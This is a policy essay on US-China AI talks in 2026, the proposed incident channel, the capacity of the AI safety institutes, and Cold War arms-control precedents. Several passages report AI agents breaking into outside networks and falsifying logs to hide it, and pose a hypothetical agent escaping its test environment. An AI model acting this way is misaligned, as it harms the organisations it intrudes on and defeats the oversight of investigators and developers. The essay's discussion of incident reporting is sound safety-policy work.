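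In Peru in November 2024, the United States and China reached their main AI agreement of the Biden period, which was to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Leaders can make that promise without testing how well any particular model performs, though it is harder to check that the other side keeps it.

### From the alarm over Mythos to a dialogue

Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but that they had not seemed very interested. The newspaper reported that officials began exploring an emergency channel in spring 2026 because the debut of Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed both capitals. Daniel Remler, who worked on AI policy at the State Department and took part in Geneva, said that many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair". The model's capabilities had made the risks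 harder to dismiss as academic, without any American evaluator having to travel to Beijing.

By September, Center also saw more Chinese researchers taking the risks seriously, the country's leaders speaking a little more openly about safety, and China growing more confident because it had several capable models of its own. He still doubted that Beijing would put AI risk ahead of its geopolitical ambitions, and he advised American negotiators to have a way to "test, press and verify" whatever China agreed to.

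Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the new talks during Trump's visit to Beijing in May. He said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices so that "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models" (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). He added that the talks were possible because the United States was in the lead.

Bessent continued the talks in New York on 20 September with He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative. The meeting was mainly about trade. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI in its headline but covers it in only one sentence, at the end. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), Bessent had concentrated on creating an incident channel.

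Trump and Xi approved the channel at their summit in Washington a few days later, along with a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. The White House called the new forum the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both sides had accepted the term. The Chinese foreign ministry called it the "China-US AI Dialogue", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. This difference is harmless because both names clearly refer to the same technology, but a similar difference over the word "incident" would cause problems.

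On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the two governments to compare how they test advanced models before release. The speech, quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), brought the dialogue close to the institutes' own work. A Treasury official could easily share the Network's guidance on automated evaluations, which is public. Follow-up questions about elicitation would be harder, because someone who does not run tests would struggle to judge which answers were safe to give and which revealed too much.

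### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

The two leaders met again in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. In the days before, Washington had tightened its controls on advanced chips and signed a declaration with nine partners on protecting AI supply chains. China's foreign ministry responded to the declaration by opposing "closed, exclusive groupings", according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Export controls, which had diverted the conversation in Geneva, were back on the agenda.

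The best-known result concerned weapons. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Xinhua wrote that Xi had told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and ensure that it "remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xi's words are compatible with Bessent's account but do not specifically mention military decisions.

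Trump said that he and Xi both considered at least minimal safeguards a good thing. When a reporter asked what minimal safeguards would mean, he replied that they had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. Leaders usually leave definitions to their staff, so his answer is unremarkable if the staff were discussing them. It isn't clear whether they were, or whether the expected exchange of testing practices took place in Shenzhen.

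### Officials, executives and absent evaluators

The published accounts name few of the people in these meetings, and complete lists of the delegations do not seem to be public.

| Meeting | Americans named | Chinese named | Company executives named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Chhabra, Center | Yang Tao | None |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Trump, Bessent | Xi | Jensen Huang of Nvidia, in the US delegation |
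| New York, September 2026 | Bessent, Greer | He Lifeng | None |
| Washington, September 2026 | Trump | Xi | Huang; Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk expected at the state dinner |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Trump, Bessent, Secretary of State Marco Rubio | Xi | None |

No evaluator from either country appears among them. That is weak evidence that none attended, since reporters at a leaders' summit have little reason to identify a technical adviser, but stronger evidence that none led the AI talks. Bessent runs the Treasury, which has no AI testing body, and his usual counterpart is responsible for trade and the economy.

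Huang was a late addition to the Beijing delegation, which shows that the White House could make room for someone from outside government at short notice. But his presence is easier to explain by trade than by safety, because Nvidia makes chips and Washington was deciding at the time which of them it would let Chinese companies buy. He had resigned as head of Nvidia by the Shenzhen meeting.

Altman and Musk know more about the models themselves. They were due to attend the state dinner with Xi in September, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, and both had supported Anthropic's call to pace the development of frontier AI. But a dinner is not a negotiating session, and the head of a company could not take the place of a government evaluator, even if he understood every test result, because his own company might have caused the incident the two governments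 needed to discuss.

### What an incident channel needs

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent's hacking skills, and the agent escapes the test environment and enters a Shanghai hospital's computer network. The Chinese authorities see an intrusion from an American address and have to decide whether it is an attack. The channel is meant for cases like this, but several things have to work before it can carry a useful warning.

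The company first has to notice what its agent has done and tell its own government. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both countries would need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Companies do not always notice at once. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic found that its own models had compromised three other organisations, according to an article from the German Marshall Fund. The article also lists an incident involving a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi-K3, so either country might have to warn the other.

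These domestic systems exist only in part. The federal review of new American models is voluntary and takes place before release, so it might not reveal what happened during a company's own test. California requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents, but to a state office. China has general rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents. Neither country seems to have a national reporting requirement designed to supply this channel.

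Next, someone has to compare the report with an agreed threshold. The experts who spoke to VOA expected different thresholds. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. In the Shanghai case, the Americans would have to call as soon as the agent got in if Triolo's threshold applied, but under Chan's they could wait until it had damaged something, by which time the Chinese might already have responded.

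Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, would separate accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The Chinese authorities would most want to make this distinction, but nobody may know in the first hours which kind of incident has occurred. She also said that an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both countries' leaders. The governments might therefore need a low threshold for contact between specialists and a higher one for alerting the two leaders.

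Neither side has published any threshold. Berkowitz wrote in September that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times before the Shenzhen meeting, said the real questions were whether the text defined an incident and "who sits at each end".

The people who send and receive a report must be able to judge it. In the Hugging Face case, the agents tried to hide what they were doing by falsifying logs, which investigators normally use to reconstruct an intrusion. An official who forwarded the company's logs to Beijing could unknowingly pass on a false account. A specialist would look for other evidence, such as the target's records, and ask whether the agents were still active, what instructions they had received and whether a person had directed them.

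Good judgement also keeps the channel from filling with false alarms. As an invented example, suppose companies send the American government 500 reports a year, of which five describe a real danger to China. If the staff recognise 90% of the dangerous cases but also pass on 5% of the harmless ones, they will send Beijing four or five real warnings and about 25 false alarms, so roughly 85% of the messages will be mistaken. If better staff cut the error rate on harmless cases to 1%, the false share would fall to about half. The same problem arises whenever dangerous cases are rare. A government that receives mostly false alarms will learn to ignore them, and one that suspects the sender of withholding warnings will not take silence as a sign of safety.

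Triolo expected the channel to need dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. Neither government has publicly assigned the job to anyone. By mid-November the mechanism was not yet operating, and contact had relied largely on senior officials speaking directly to one another, according to sources quoted by VOA. Bessent and He can reach their leaders quickly, but they would need someone else to determine whether a log is genuine.

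Even if a warning is correct, the Americans might have to explain how the agent got in to convince China that the intrusion was accidental. That would reveal a weakness in the hospital's network and one of the model's capabilities. Triolo said the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information. They could agree in advance on a short form that gives the time, the systems affected, whether the agent is still running and how to block it, but leaves out the model's design. Evaluators and cybersecurity specialists would be well placed to write it.

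The benefits of better staffing can be exaggerated. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought the limited results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship could support. He may be right about a broad agreement on AI, but his point applies less to the incident channel, because both leaders have already approved it and much of what remains is detailed work. Evaluators could draft a threshold and practise with invented incidents, but they would still need their leaders' permission to share the results.

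### The US institute's capacity

The US institute is the obvious American candidate for this work, but it was in poor condition by November 2026. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

If each specialist cost roughly $250,000 a year, including overheads, the American institute's whole budget would pay for 40 people and no computing. Keeping two of them on duty around the clock would take 336 working hours a week, or more than eight full-time staff even before holidays and training. The institute would spend over a fifth of its budget on staffing the telephone line, while it also had to test new models, write standards for agents and take part in the Network. It could share the duty with the government's cybersecurity agencies, but they would still need people who understand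 how models behave.

The institute has also lacked stable leadership. It hired a director in April 2026, but the government fired them within days. The replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after roughly three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has since also served as acting director. Staff can run tests without a permanent director, but they have a harder time committing the institute to a new duty, asking for money or insisting on a place in talks that the Treasury leads.

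By August the institute had stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and members of Congress were asking why. The institute could still help with an incident, since the two governments would exchange warnings privately, but secrecy matters more for the promised exchange on testing. Chinese evaluators can study a published method and try to repeat it before a meeting. If the method is unpublished, they have only the Americans' word for it until somebody explains it to them.

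Some of the weakness is not the institute's fault. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies the evaluation of agents, told the Associated Press that there was still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. Older methods check only the final result, such as whether an agent has booked the right flight. An evaluator who does not check every step could miss a serious mistake. Checking each step would also be essential in the Shanghai case, where the outcome is known and the question is how the agent reached it.

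Two former officials told the Associated Press that the institute's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. An earlier report had described a plan to move three of them there. Critics worry that the White House could politicise decisions on cybersecurity or biological weapons, and alter or mute the institute's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to do such work. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice saw a wider move to treat model safety as a national security issue, which in his view favours secrecy and neglects consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

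Others reply that being closer to the president could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. The existing arrangement has given it little influence or money to lose. Their argument is strongest for the incident channel, because a specialist who concludes that an intrusion was an accident needs to reach the White House quickly, and going through NIST and the Commerce Department could waste hours.

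But an informal reporting line gives it few protections. Its staff would get access to the White House without any rule about who may change their findings, and the Associated Press did not report any new funding. The publication halt makes the critics' concern harder to dismiss, because outsiders can't compare the testers' findings with the White House's account of them. It does not prove the critics right, since it began before the reported change and may have another cause. The government could reduce the conflict by letting specialists send urgent warnings straight to the White House and having a permanent director decide, under published rules, what to release about routine tests.

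### China's counterpart

China's nearest equivalent to the institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association. Chinese universities, laboratories and research bodies launched it in February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit, largely to give foreign AI safety institutes a Chinese partner. It is a network of existing organisations rather than a government department, and its members include Tsinghua University and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry.

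The association is therefore close to the state but does not clearly speak for it. Several members depend on government bodies, and some evaluate models, but the association has no known power to make a company hand over a model or report an incident. The US institute also relies on companies' cooperation, but it is part of a government department, so its staff can receive official instructions and classified information through normal channels.

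That difference may be an advantage in an exchange on testing methods. Like the experts in Thailand, researchers from the association could discuss how to grade a model's answers with less risk that either side would take a remark as official policy. The association would be poorly suited to handling emergencies, because its staff would have to find the responsible ministry before they could respond to, for example, an AI agent inside a hospital network. The Cyberspace Administration and the industry ministry, which both sent officials to Geneva in 2024, are more likely to have the necessary authority. American evaluators may therefore need one Chinese counterpart for discussing tests and another for handling incidents.

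## Geneva 1958 and Moscow 1972: technical experts in and out of arms control talks

Governments have held AI summits only since 2023, so it is too early to know how well a text negotiated without specialists holds up. Two Cold War negotiations have a much longer record. In Geneva in 1958, scientists negotiated themselves. In Moscow in 1972, President Richard Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, settled the last points of a missile agreement while most of the American negotiating team was in Helsinki.

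### Scientists at the table in Geneva

In the late 1950s the United States wanted a working control system before any ban on nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union wanted the ban first. President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that scientists find out whether anyone could police a ban. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev objected that a test ban was a political matter, but agreed in May 1958 to a meeting of scientists. According to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), the Soviets expected the meeting to be a formality on the way to a treaty, while the Americans wanted to learn whether a treaty was feasible.

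The Conference of Experts met from 1 July to 21 August. The United States, Britain, France and Canada sent a single Western team, while the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania sent separate delegations. The American delegates were the physicists James Fisk, Robert Bacher and Ernest Lawrence, with about a dozen scientific advisers and three fairly junior observers from the State Department. Yevgeny Fedorov, a geophysicist, led the Soviet delegation, but it included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin.

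The American choice of experts was political too. Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* describes Lawrence as an opponent of a test ban, Bacher as a moderate supporter and Fisk as neutral. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles nevertheless told reporters that he did not expect the scientists to need political guidance.

*Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, Scoville's insider account, which the CIA later released, describes how expertise could influence the talks. The Soviets had claimed from theory that monitors could detect an explosion's sound waves at very long range. Overnight, three Western scientists analysed more than 200 observations of real tests and found that the practical ranges were much shorter. The Soviets accepted the Western text with minor changes. But they took several weeks to accept sampling flights for radioactive debris, apparently because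 they needed instructions from Moscow about aircraft that might also be used for spying.

The experts could also damage their own case. An American expert said shielding had hidden the radio signal from one explosion, then had to admit the bomb had gone off 75 feet underground. The Soviets ridiculed the claim and never fully accepted it, even after the Americans produced better evidence.

### How the experts arrived at 160 to 170 posts

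Underground tests were the hardest to police, because explosions and earthquakes both send waves through the Earth. The experts accepted only one way to tell them apart, which was the direction in which the ground first moved. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, so its first wave should move the ground up at every distant station, whereas an earthquake's should move it down at some of them. This "first motion" can be faint, and the Western scientists wanted clear readings from at least five stations.

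The size of the network depended on the smallest explosion it had to identify. Two American physicists calculated that identifying explosions of one kiloton, the force of 1,000 tons of TNT, would take about 650 stations worldwide. The Soviets proposed 100 to 110. William Penney, the head of the British team, offered a compromise of 160 to 170 land stations and about ten ships. It was designed for explosions of five kilotons, about a third of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

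The Soviets accepted the network, although it would put 15 to 20 posts on their territory, each with 30 or more staff. The experts estimated that it would identify 90% of earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion. That would leave 20 to 100 unidentified events a year, and inspectors would have to visit the sites.

The experts did not settle who could order a visit to the site of a suspicious event. The West wanted every such event to lead to a visit, while the Soviets wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member state. The scientists could design a monitoring network without resolving this, so they left it to the diplomats.

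### New data undermine the agreed figures

On 22 August Eisenhower (1958) welcomed the experts' conclusion that supervision of a ban was technically possible. Political talks opened in Geneva on 31 October. But the figures for underground tests came from a single nuclear explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test called Rainier. That October the United States carried out several more underground tests in the Hardtack II series. Their signals were only about 60% as strong as scientists had expected from Rainier, and the first motion was harder to read.

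American officials met on 30 December to decide what to do. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* includes a group of seismologists' finding that the experts' statements about five kilotons "apply more nearly to about 20 KT". Fisk was at the meeting and could explain that the Americans had not ruled out a revision when they presented the Rainier data. The officials decided to show the new results to the Soviets before announcing them at home. James Wadsworth, the chief American negotiator, expected the Soviets to be suspicious at first but thought they would probably accept the data.

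The Soviets refused to discuss the American data for most of 1959, saying that the Americans had used different instruments from those specified in Geneva. Meanwhile, American estimates of how hard it would be to detect tests got worse. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion, instead of the 20 to 100 estimated earlier. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, calculated that a bomb set off in a large enough cavity might produce a signal up to 300 times weaker. The Soviets asked why a country that wanted an agreement would spend money on ways to evade it.

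Scientists from both sides met again in November 1959 and argued over the same few explosions. As Barth recounts, the Americans related an explosion's seismic magnitude *M* to its yield *Y*, in kilotons, by *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*. The Soviets preferred *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*.

The formulas give almost the same magnitude at 20 kilotons (4.95 and 5.07) but differ more at one kiloton (3.65 and 4.2). Weak earthquakes are much more common than strong ones, so this gap had a large effect on the estimated number of earthquakes at least as strong as a one-kiloton test. The American estimate was 25,000 a year. The Soviets began with 7,400 and ended with 3,000. Part of the disagreement was over whether to use readings from stations between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from an explosion, where the Earth's structure weakens the waves. The Americans included these readings and the Soviets left them out.

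Every scientist's position matched his nationality, even though the Americans disagreed among themselves about a test ban. Hans Bethe, who supported a ban, defended the cavity theory alongside Latter, who opposed one. Barth found no evidence in the official records that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, and he considered the Americans' concern genuine. Each group could choose a defensible reading of uncertain data that suited its government.

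The political talks never regained the simple basis the experts had given them. In April 1959 Eisenhower proposed banning only the tests that monitors could reliably detect. In 1960 the United States proposed allowing underground tests below magnitude 4.75, which it equated with about 20 kilotons. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 did not ban underground tests, and six countries conducted more than 1,500 of them over the next three decades.

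Seismology was one of several obstacles to a full test ban. In the last round of bargaining, President John F. Kennedy wanted eight to ten inspections a year on Soviet territory, and Khrushchev would accept only two or three. Kennedy also doubted that he could get a full ban through the Senate. But the belief that monitors could not identify underground tests strengthened its opponents.

That belief turned out to be wrong. Romney had predicted that 100 to 500 of the indistinguishable earthquakes each year would occur in the Soviet Union and China. Richards and Zavales write that by the early 1970s the actual number was approximately zero, and they conclude that the 1958 network would have performed far better than its designers expected. The Americans were right to report the new data, even though a government that had ignored them and built the network would, by luck, have had a working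 system.

### Moscow without the delegation

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT, took up most of Nixon's first term. Gerard Smith led the American delegation, but Kissinger also negotiated privately with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Arms Control Wonk's *Gerard C. Smith* gives three reasons for this second channel: Nixon and Kissinger distrusted the bureaucracy, wanted to control the talks and wanted credit for a successful summit. On 19 May 1972, while the delegation was in Helsinki, Kissinger told Smith that Nixon wanted a final agreement by the 24th (Kissinger 1972). When Nixon reached Moscow on the 22nd, the two governments still disagreed about missile silos and submarines.

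The agreement would freeze the number of land-based missiles but let each side modernise them. A limit on silo size would stop either side from replacing small missiles with much larger ones. On 22 May a working group in Helsinki agreed on a phrase that ruled out any "significant increase" in silo dimensions. Nixon wanted a number he could defend in the Senate. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he suggested 15% to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and left "the details to be worked out by professors". Brezhnev replied that the experts in Helsinki knew the finer points better than he did and that it would be best to use their formula.

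By 25 May the United States had different positions on the wording in Moscow and Helsinki. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversations*, Kissinger began by accepting a Soviet text that allowed no increase at all. The foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, then offered to put the word "substantially" back as a concession. Kissinger complained that he had only just obtained his government's approval for the stricter text. Leonid Smirnov, a deputy chairman of the Soviet Council of Ministers, pointed out that the American delegation in Helsinki had formally proposed the working group's wording that same day.

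Nixon's 15% figure made the experts' phrase more precise but raised the question of what the figure applied to. Kissinger had spoken of volume on 23 May and of dimensions two days later. The difference mattered because a silo 15% wider and 15% deeper has about 52% more volume (1.15³ is 1.52).

### Which submarines count towards 740

The submarine dispute was about which missiles to count. The Soviets could have up to 950 modern missiles on 62 submarines, but above a starting figure of 740 they had to scrap an old missile for each new one. They also had two older types of submarine, the nuclear-powered H-class, which carried about 30 missiles in all, and the diesel-powered G-class, which carried about 70. If the 740 included these old missiles, the Soviets would start with fewer modern ones and have to scrap more old ones to reach 950.

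| Missiles included in the 740 | Modern missiles at the start | Old missiles to scrap to reach 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Modern submarines only | 740 | 210 |
| Modern submarines and H-class | 710 | 240 |
| Modern submarines, H-class and G-class | 640 | 310 |

Kissinger wanted to include both old classes of submarine. Gromyko said nobody had ever raised old submarines in Helsinki, and Kissinger replied that the American draft of 19 May had covered them. The people who had presented that draft could have settled the point quickly, but they were in Helsinki. Kissinger then noticed that the Soviet text referred to missiles on "nuclear" submarines and asked whether this included the H-class. Smirnov said it always had. Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that he and the negotiators in Helsinki had all missed this, so the experts' absence did not cause that misunderstanding.

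After a break for the ballet, Kissinger offered a compromise under which the diesel submarines' missiles would not count unless the Soviets replaced them with modern ones. Dobrynin asked for a Russian text, and Kissinger answered that he had no Russian expert on his staff. Kissinger also proposed keeping the word "significantly" for the silos and defining it as 10–15%. The meeting ended after midnight without an agreement, but the Soviets gave way the next day and the two governments signed.

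The compromise depended on the word "modern", which Kissinger's one-sentence draft did not define. He and Dobrynin signed a clarification that July. State Department historians summed up the summit's results as "Substantial Achievement Marred by Considerable Confusion" in *Historical Research Project No. 1454 United States-Soviet Summits 1972-1979* (1985), a study that the CIA later released. They wrote that the rough negotiating process later helped opponents of détente, the policy of easing tensions with Moscow, to question whether the policy could last.

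### What Smith and Kissinger said about the distance

Kissinger telephoned Smith for advice on the evening of 25 May. Smith's reply left Helsinki at about 11:55 p.m. Moscow time, after the last session had begun. In *Backchannel Message From the Head of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Delegation*, Smith (1972) wrote that he did not feel "sufficiently clued in to Moscow exchanges to give categorical advice", but he suggested a fallback close to Kissinger's compromise. He also explained that the diesel fleet carried 60 old missiles on 20 submarines and ten modern missiles on two test submarines, which Kissinger's draft did not mention.

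Smith then had second thoughts and sent a harder message warning against a "free ride" for the Soviets. Kissinger replied sharply that the 60 missiles made up less than 3% of the Soviet force, had a range of only 300 to 700 miles, and could be fired only after the submarines surfaced. In his memoirs, he attributed Smith's change of mind to frustration at being so far removed from the end of "his own negotiation". Smith complained in his own memoir of "high-level and somewhat erratic participation" by Nixon and Kissinger.

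Kissinger had the better argument about the old missiles, and Smith's first message suggests that the delegation might have accepted much the same bargain. The absence of Smith's team probably made little difference to the number of missiles. But Smith was right about the process, because his team's absence allowed the American positions to diverge and left him unable to give firm advice on an agreement he had spent more than two years negotiating.

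### What carries over to AI

The Geneva experts based a precise threshold on one underground test, and new data undermined it within months. The two sides had no accepted way to revise the figure, so the Soviets could treat a correction as an attack on the agreement. AI test results can go out of date just as quickly, as the UK institute's first results for Claude Mythos Preview did. A declaration that includes a threshold based on such a test should also give the test's date and method and explain how governments can revise the figure.

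Being a scientist also does not guarantee neutrality. The 1959 meeting failed despite having excellent specialists on both sides. An AI evaluator who travels with a delegation might be just as likely to interpret an ambiguous score in their government's favor.

The comparison is weakest on measurement. An explosion's yield has a true physical value, so further tests could eventually show which side had been closer. An AI model's ability to help an attacker has no standard unit, and the score depends on how evaluators elicit that ability. The Network's members still disagree about what an evaluation needs, and developers may replace a model before anyone resolves a dispute about it. Seismologists split along national lines over the same five explosions, and AI evaluators could do so more easily.

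Access also differs. Seismometers can record a test thousands of kilometres away without the tester's permission, and the parties to the 1963 treaty relied on their own equipment of this kind to monitor it. An institute can't examine an unreleased AI model from a distance. The model also usually belongs to a private company, whereas the American and Soviet governments owned the weapons under negotiation.

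The legal stakes at AI summits are also lower. In 1972, the choice of which submarines to count could change by 100 the number of old missiles the Soviets had to scrap. A badly defined phrase in the Paris or New Delhi declaration creates no such obligation, so leaving out the specialists does less harm, at least at first. Arms control is a closer model for the incident channel between the United States and China, because that channel depends on an agreed threshold.

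Two cases are too few to show how often the absence of experts spoils an agreement, and neither negotiation was held both with and without them for comparison. The 1963 talks in Moscow show that having a specialist on one side may not be enough. In a final attempt at a comprehensive test ban, the American delegation tried to arrange meetings between its one seismologist, Frank Press, and Soviet seismologists. The Soviets replied that their seismologists were all out of town or otherwise unavailable.

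## Arguments for and against sending institute staff to summits

Few people have argued in public about whether AI testers should be on delegations. Most published proposals are about the work of the institutes or the Network and address the question only indirectly. Some of the arguments in this section therefore come from named authors, while others are inferences from the AI summits and the two arms control negotiations.

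### What testers could do at a summit

The best-documented argument for sending testers is that they can spot untestable wording while negotiators can still change it. CSIS wrote in 2024 that the diplomats who run many international AI initiatives lack the institutes' technical knowledge. In the G7's code of conduct for AI developers, for example, governments call for "robust" and "trustworthy" systems without defining either word in technical terms. A tester would ask what behaviour would show that a system is not robust. CSIS wanted the Network to supply this expertise to other organisations, but it did not say that institute staff should join delegations.

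However, negotiators sometimes want vague wording. Two governments that disagree about how much testing is enough can both promise "appropriate" testing, and a specialist who insists on a definition may leave them with no text at all. This risk is a good reason not to give specialists the final say, but it only weakly supports leaving them out, because negotiators should know when they are accepting vague wording.

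Testers could also respond to other people's technical claims on the spot. None of the published proposals seems to make this argument, but it follows from who now attends these meetings. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies to lunch with the leaders at the G7 summit in June 2026. Suppose one of them had said that a new model refuses 99% of requests for help with a chemical weapon. If an attacker can reword a request 100 times, and each version has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one gets through is about 63%. Without a tester there to explain this, a leader who heard only the company's figure would underestimate the risk.

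The testers who know most about a model have usually learned it in confidence, so if the institute's results contradict the executive, its staff may have to keep quiet or ask a general question about method, which a well-briefed minister could ask just as well. Testers are freer to challenge claims by other states, as Western scientists did in Geneva in 1958, but they may also defend their own government's reading of uncertain data.

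Contacts made at a summit could help institute staff in a later emergency. AI Safety Asia (2026), which co-hosted a session in New Delhi on AI crises, wrote that governments lack working channels between the people responsible for technical evaluation. Its scenarios included an infrastructure system that operates in one country, runs on computers in another and affects a third. A tester in the first country would need to know whom to call in the second. *Safer together* proposed that the institutes agree on protocols for sharing data, running joint evaluations and communicating in an emergency.

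A few days at a summit would add little for institutes that already work together closely. Institutes can run joint tests without a summit, and AI Safety Asia credited joint testing with building the trust that lets regulators "pick up the phone". Britain and Canada renewed their AI security partnership in October 2026 and plan regular exchanges on evaluation methods and possibly staff exchanges. They will share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of five English-speaking countries, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*.

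Summits could be more useful for countries outside the Network. Chinese testers do not take part in its exercises, and Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) warned in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* that China might feel excluded if the summits relied heavily on the Network. American and Chinese testers who met at a summit would at least know who their counterparts are.

Attending summits might also give testers a better idea of what policymakers need them to measure. Nobody seems to have made this argument for sending them, though *Safer together* lists bridging research and policy among the tasks of a possible secretariat for the Network. A tester who had listened to health ministers might, for example, add a test of whether an agent leaks patients' records. But leaders at a summit mostly read out prepared positions, and an institute would probably learn more from regular meetings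 with the officials who wrote them.

### What a seat may cost

Sending staff to a summit takes them away from testing, and the more established institutes employed only about 20 to 30 people in late 2024, according to CSIS.

The average amount of staff time a summit takes is easy to exaggerate. An institute with 25 staff who each work 46 weeks a year has 1,150 working weeks. Sending two people to a summit for two weeks, including preparation, uses four of those weeks, or about 0.35%. The effect on a particular month's work may be much larger. If a company hands over a new model just before the summit, and only four people can run the cyber tests, sending two of them halves the team.

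Testing may also win a country more influence than sending staff to summits does. Liz Kendall, then the British technology secretary, said in April 2026 that the UK institute's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview had made many other countries keen to work with Britain, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). But someone who understands an evaluation has to explain it to the countries that ask, so an institute can't spend all its time on testing.

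An institute with a visible place in a political delegation might lose its reputation for neutrality, or companies might become less willing to share models with it. Araujo and colleagues made a related point, that institutes can collaborate with companies more easily if other agencies do the regulating. Some scientific bodies keep a similar distance from policy. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026), the panel that advises the report gives only technical feedback and endorses no particular policy. Bengio also co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI with Maria Ressa. Tanner and colleagues report that the two declined to make policy recommendations in July 2026 because they thought doing so would politicise the panel's evidence.

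Institutes belong to governments and may openly promote national interests, as NIST (2026) said the American one would, so they are not neutral in that sense. The UK institute is probably the most prominent, and it has kept its voluntary agreements with major developers, so its experience does not suggest that visibility drives companies away.

The known threat to the British institute's access to new models was political. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, later said that the institute was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be realistic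 about how long any arrangement would last. Relations between the two governments probably affect access more than a tester's presence at a summit does.

The concern about neutrality is stronger when a delegation is selling products, as the American one was in New Delhi, because institute staff who test those products may seem to endorse them by joining the delegation.

Specialists may also disclose too much, which could help malicious users and cost an institute the companies' trust. With both risks in mind, Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, sorts what the British and American institutes could share with the Network:

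- **By default:** standards for evaluation and risk management, testing software, definitions of an AI incident, and lessons about running an institute.
- **Case by case:** detailed test methods, and results from tests before release once the model is out.
- **Not by default:** results from a model that is still unreleased, access to such a model, and its weights (the numbers a model learns in training).

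Before leaving for the summit, a tester could learn which details must stay confidential. A diplomat who had never run a test might disclose a sensitive detail without recognising it, so sending diplomats instead of specialists also carries a risk of disclosure.

The worry that a tester will contradict the government is inferred, as no one has documented such a complaint. A minister might announce that a company's new safeguards work, and a foreign official might then ask the tester whether they do. An honest tester with doubts would hesitate to agree. Governments can reduce this risk by letting the tester advise but not speak, though it would be better for the minister to hear the doubts before making the announcement.

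A more serious objection, also an inference from the cases, is that testers who travel with the leaders arrive too late. In Paris and New Delhi, they would have arrived too late to affect the passages on safety and security. A leader's personal representative, known as a sherpa, usually prepares a summit in the preceding months, when a tester's comments can influence the most text.

However, diplomats changed other parts of the Paris statement in its last few days, when a delegation has the least time to consult anyone at home. And if the text is finished before the summit, governments should involve testers earlier rather than leave them out.

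### Campaigning testers and independent evaluators

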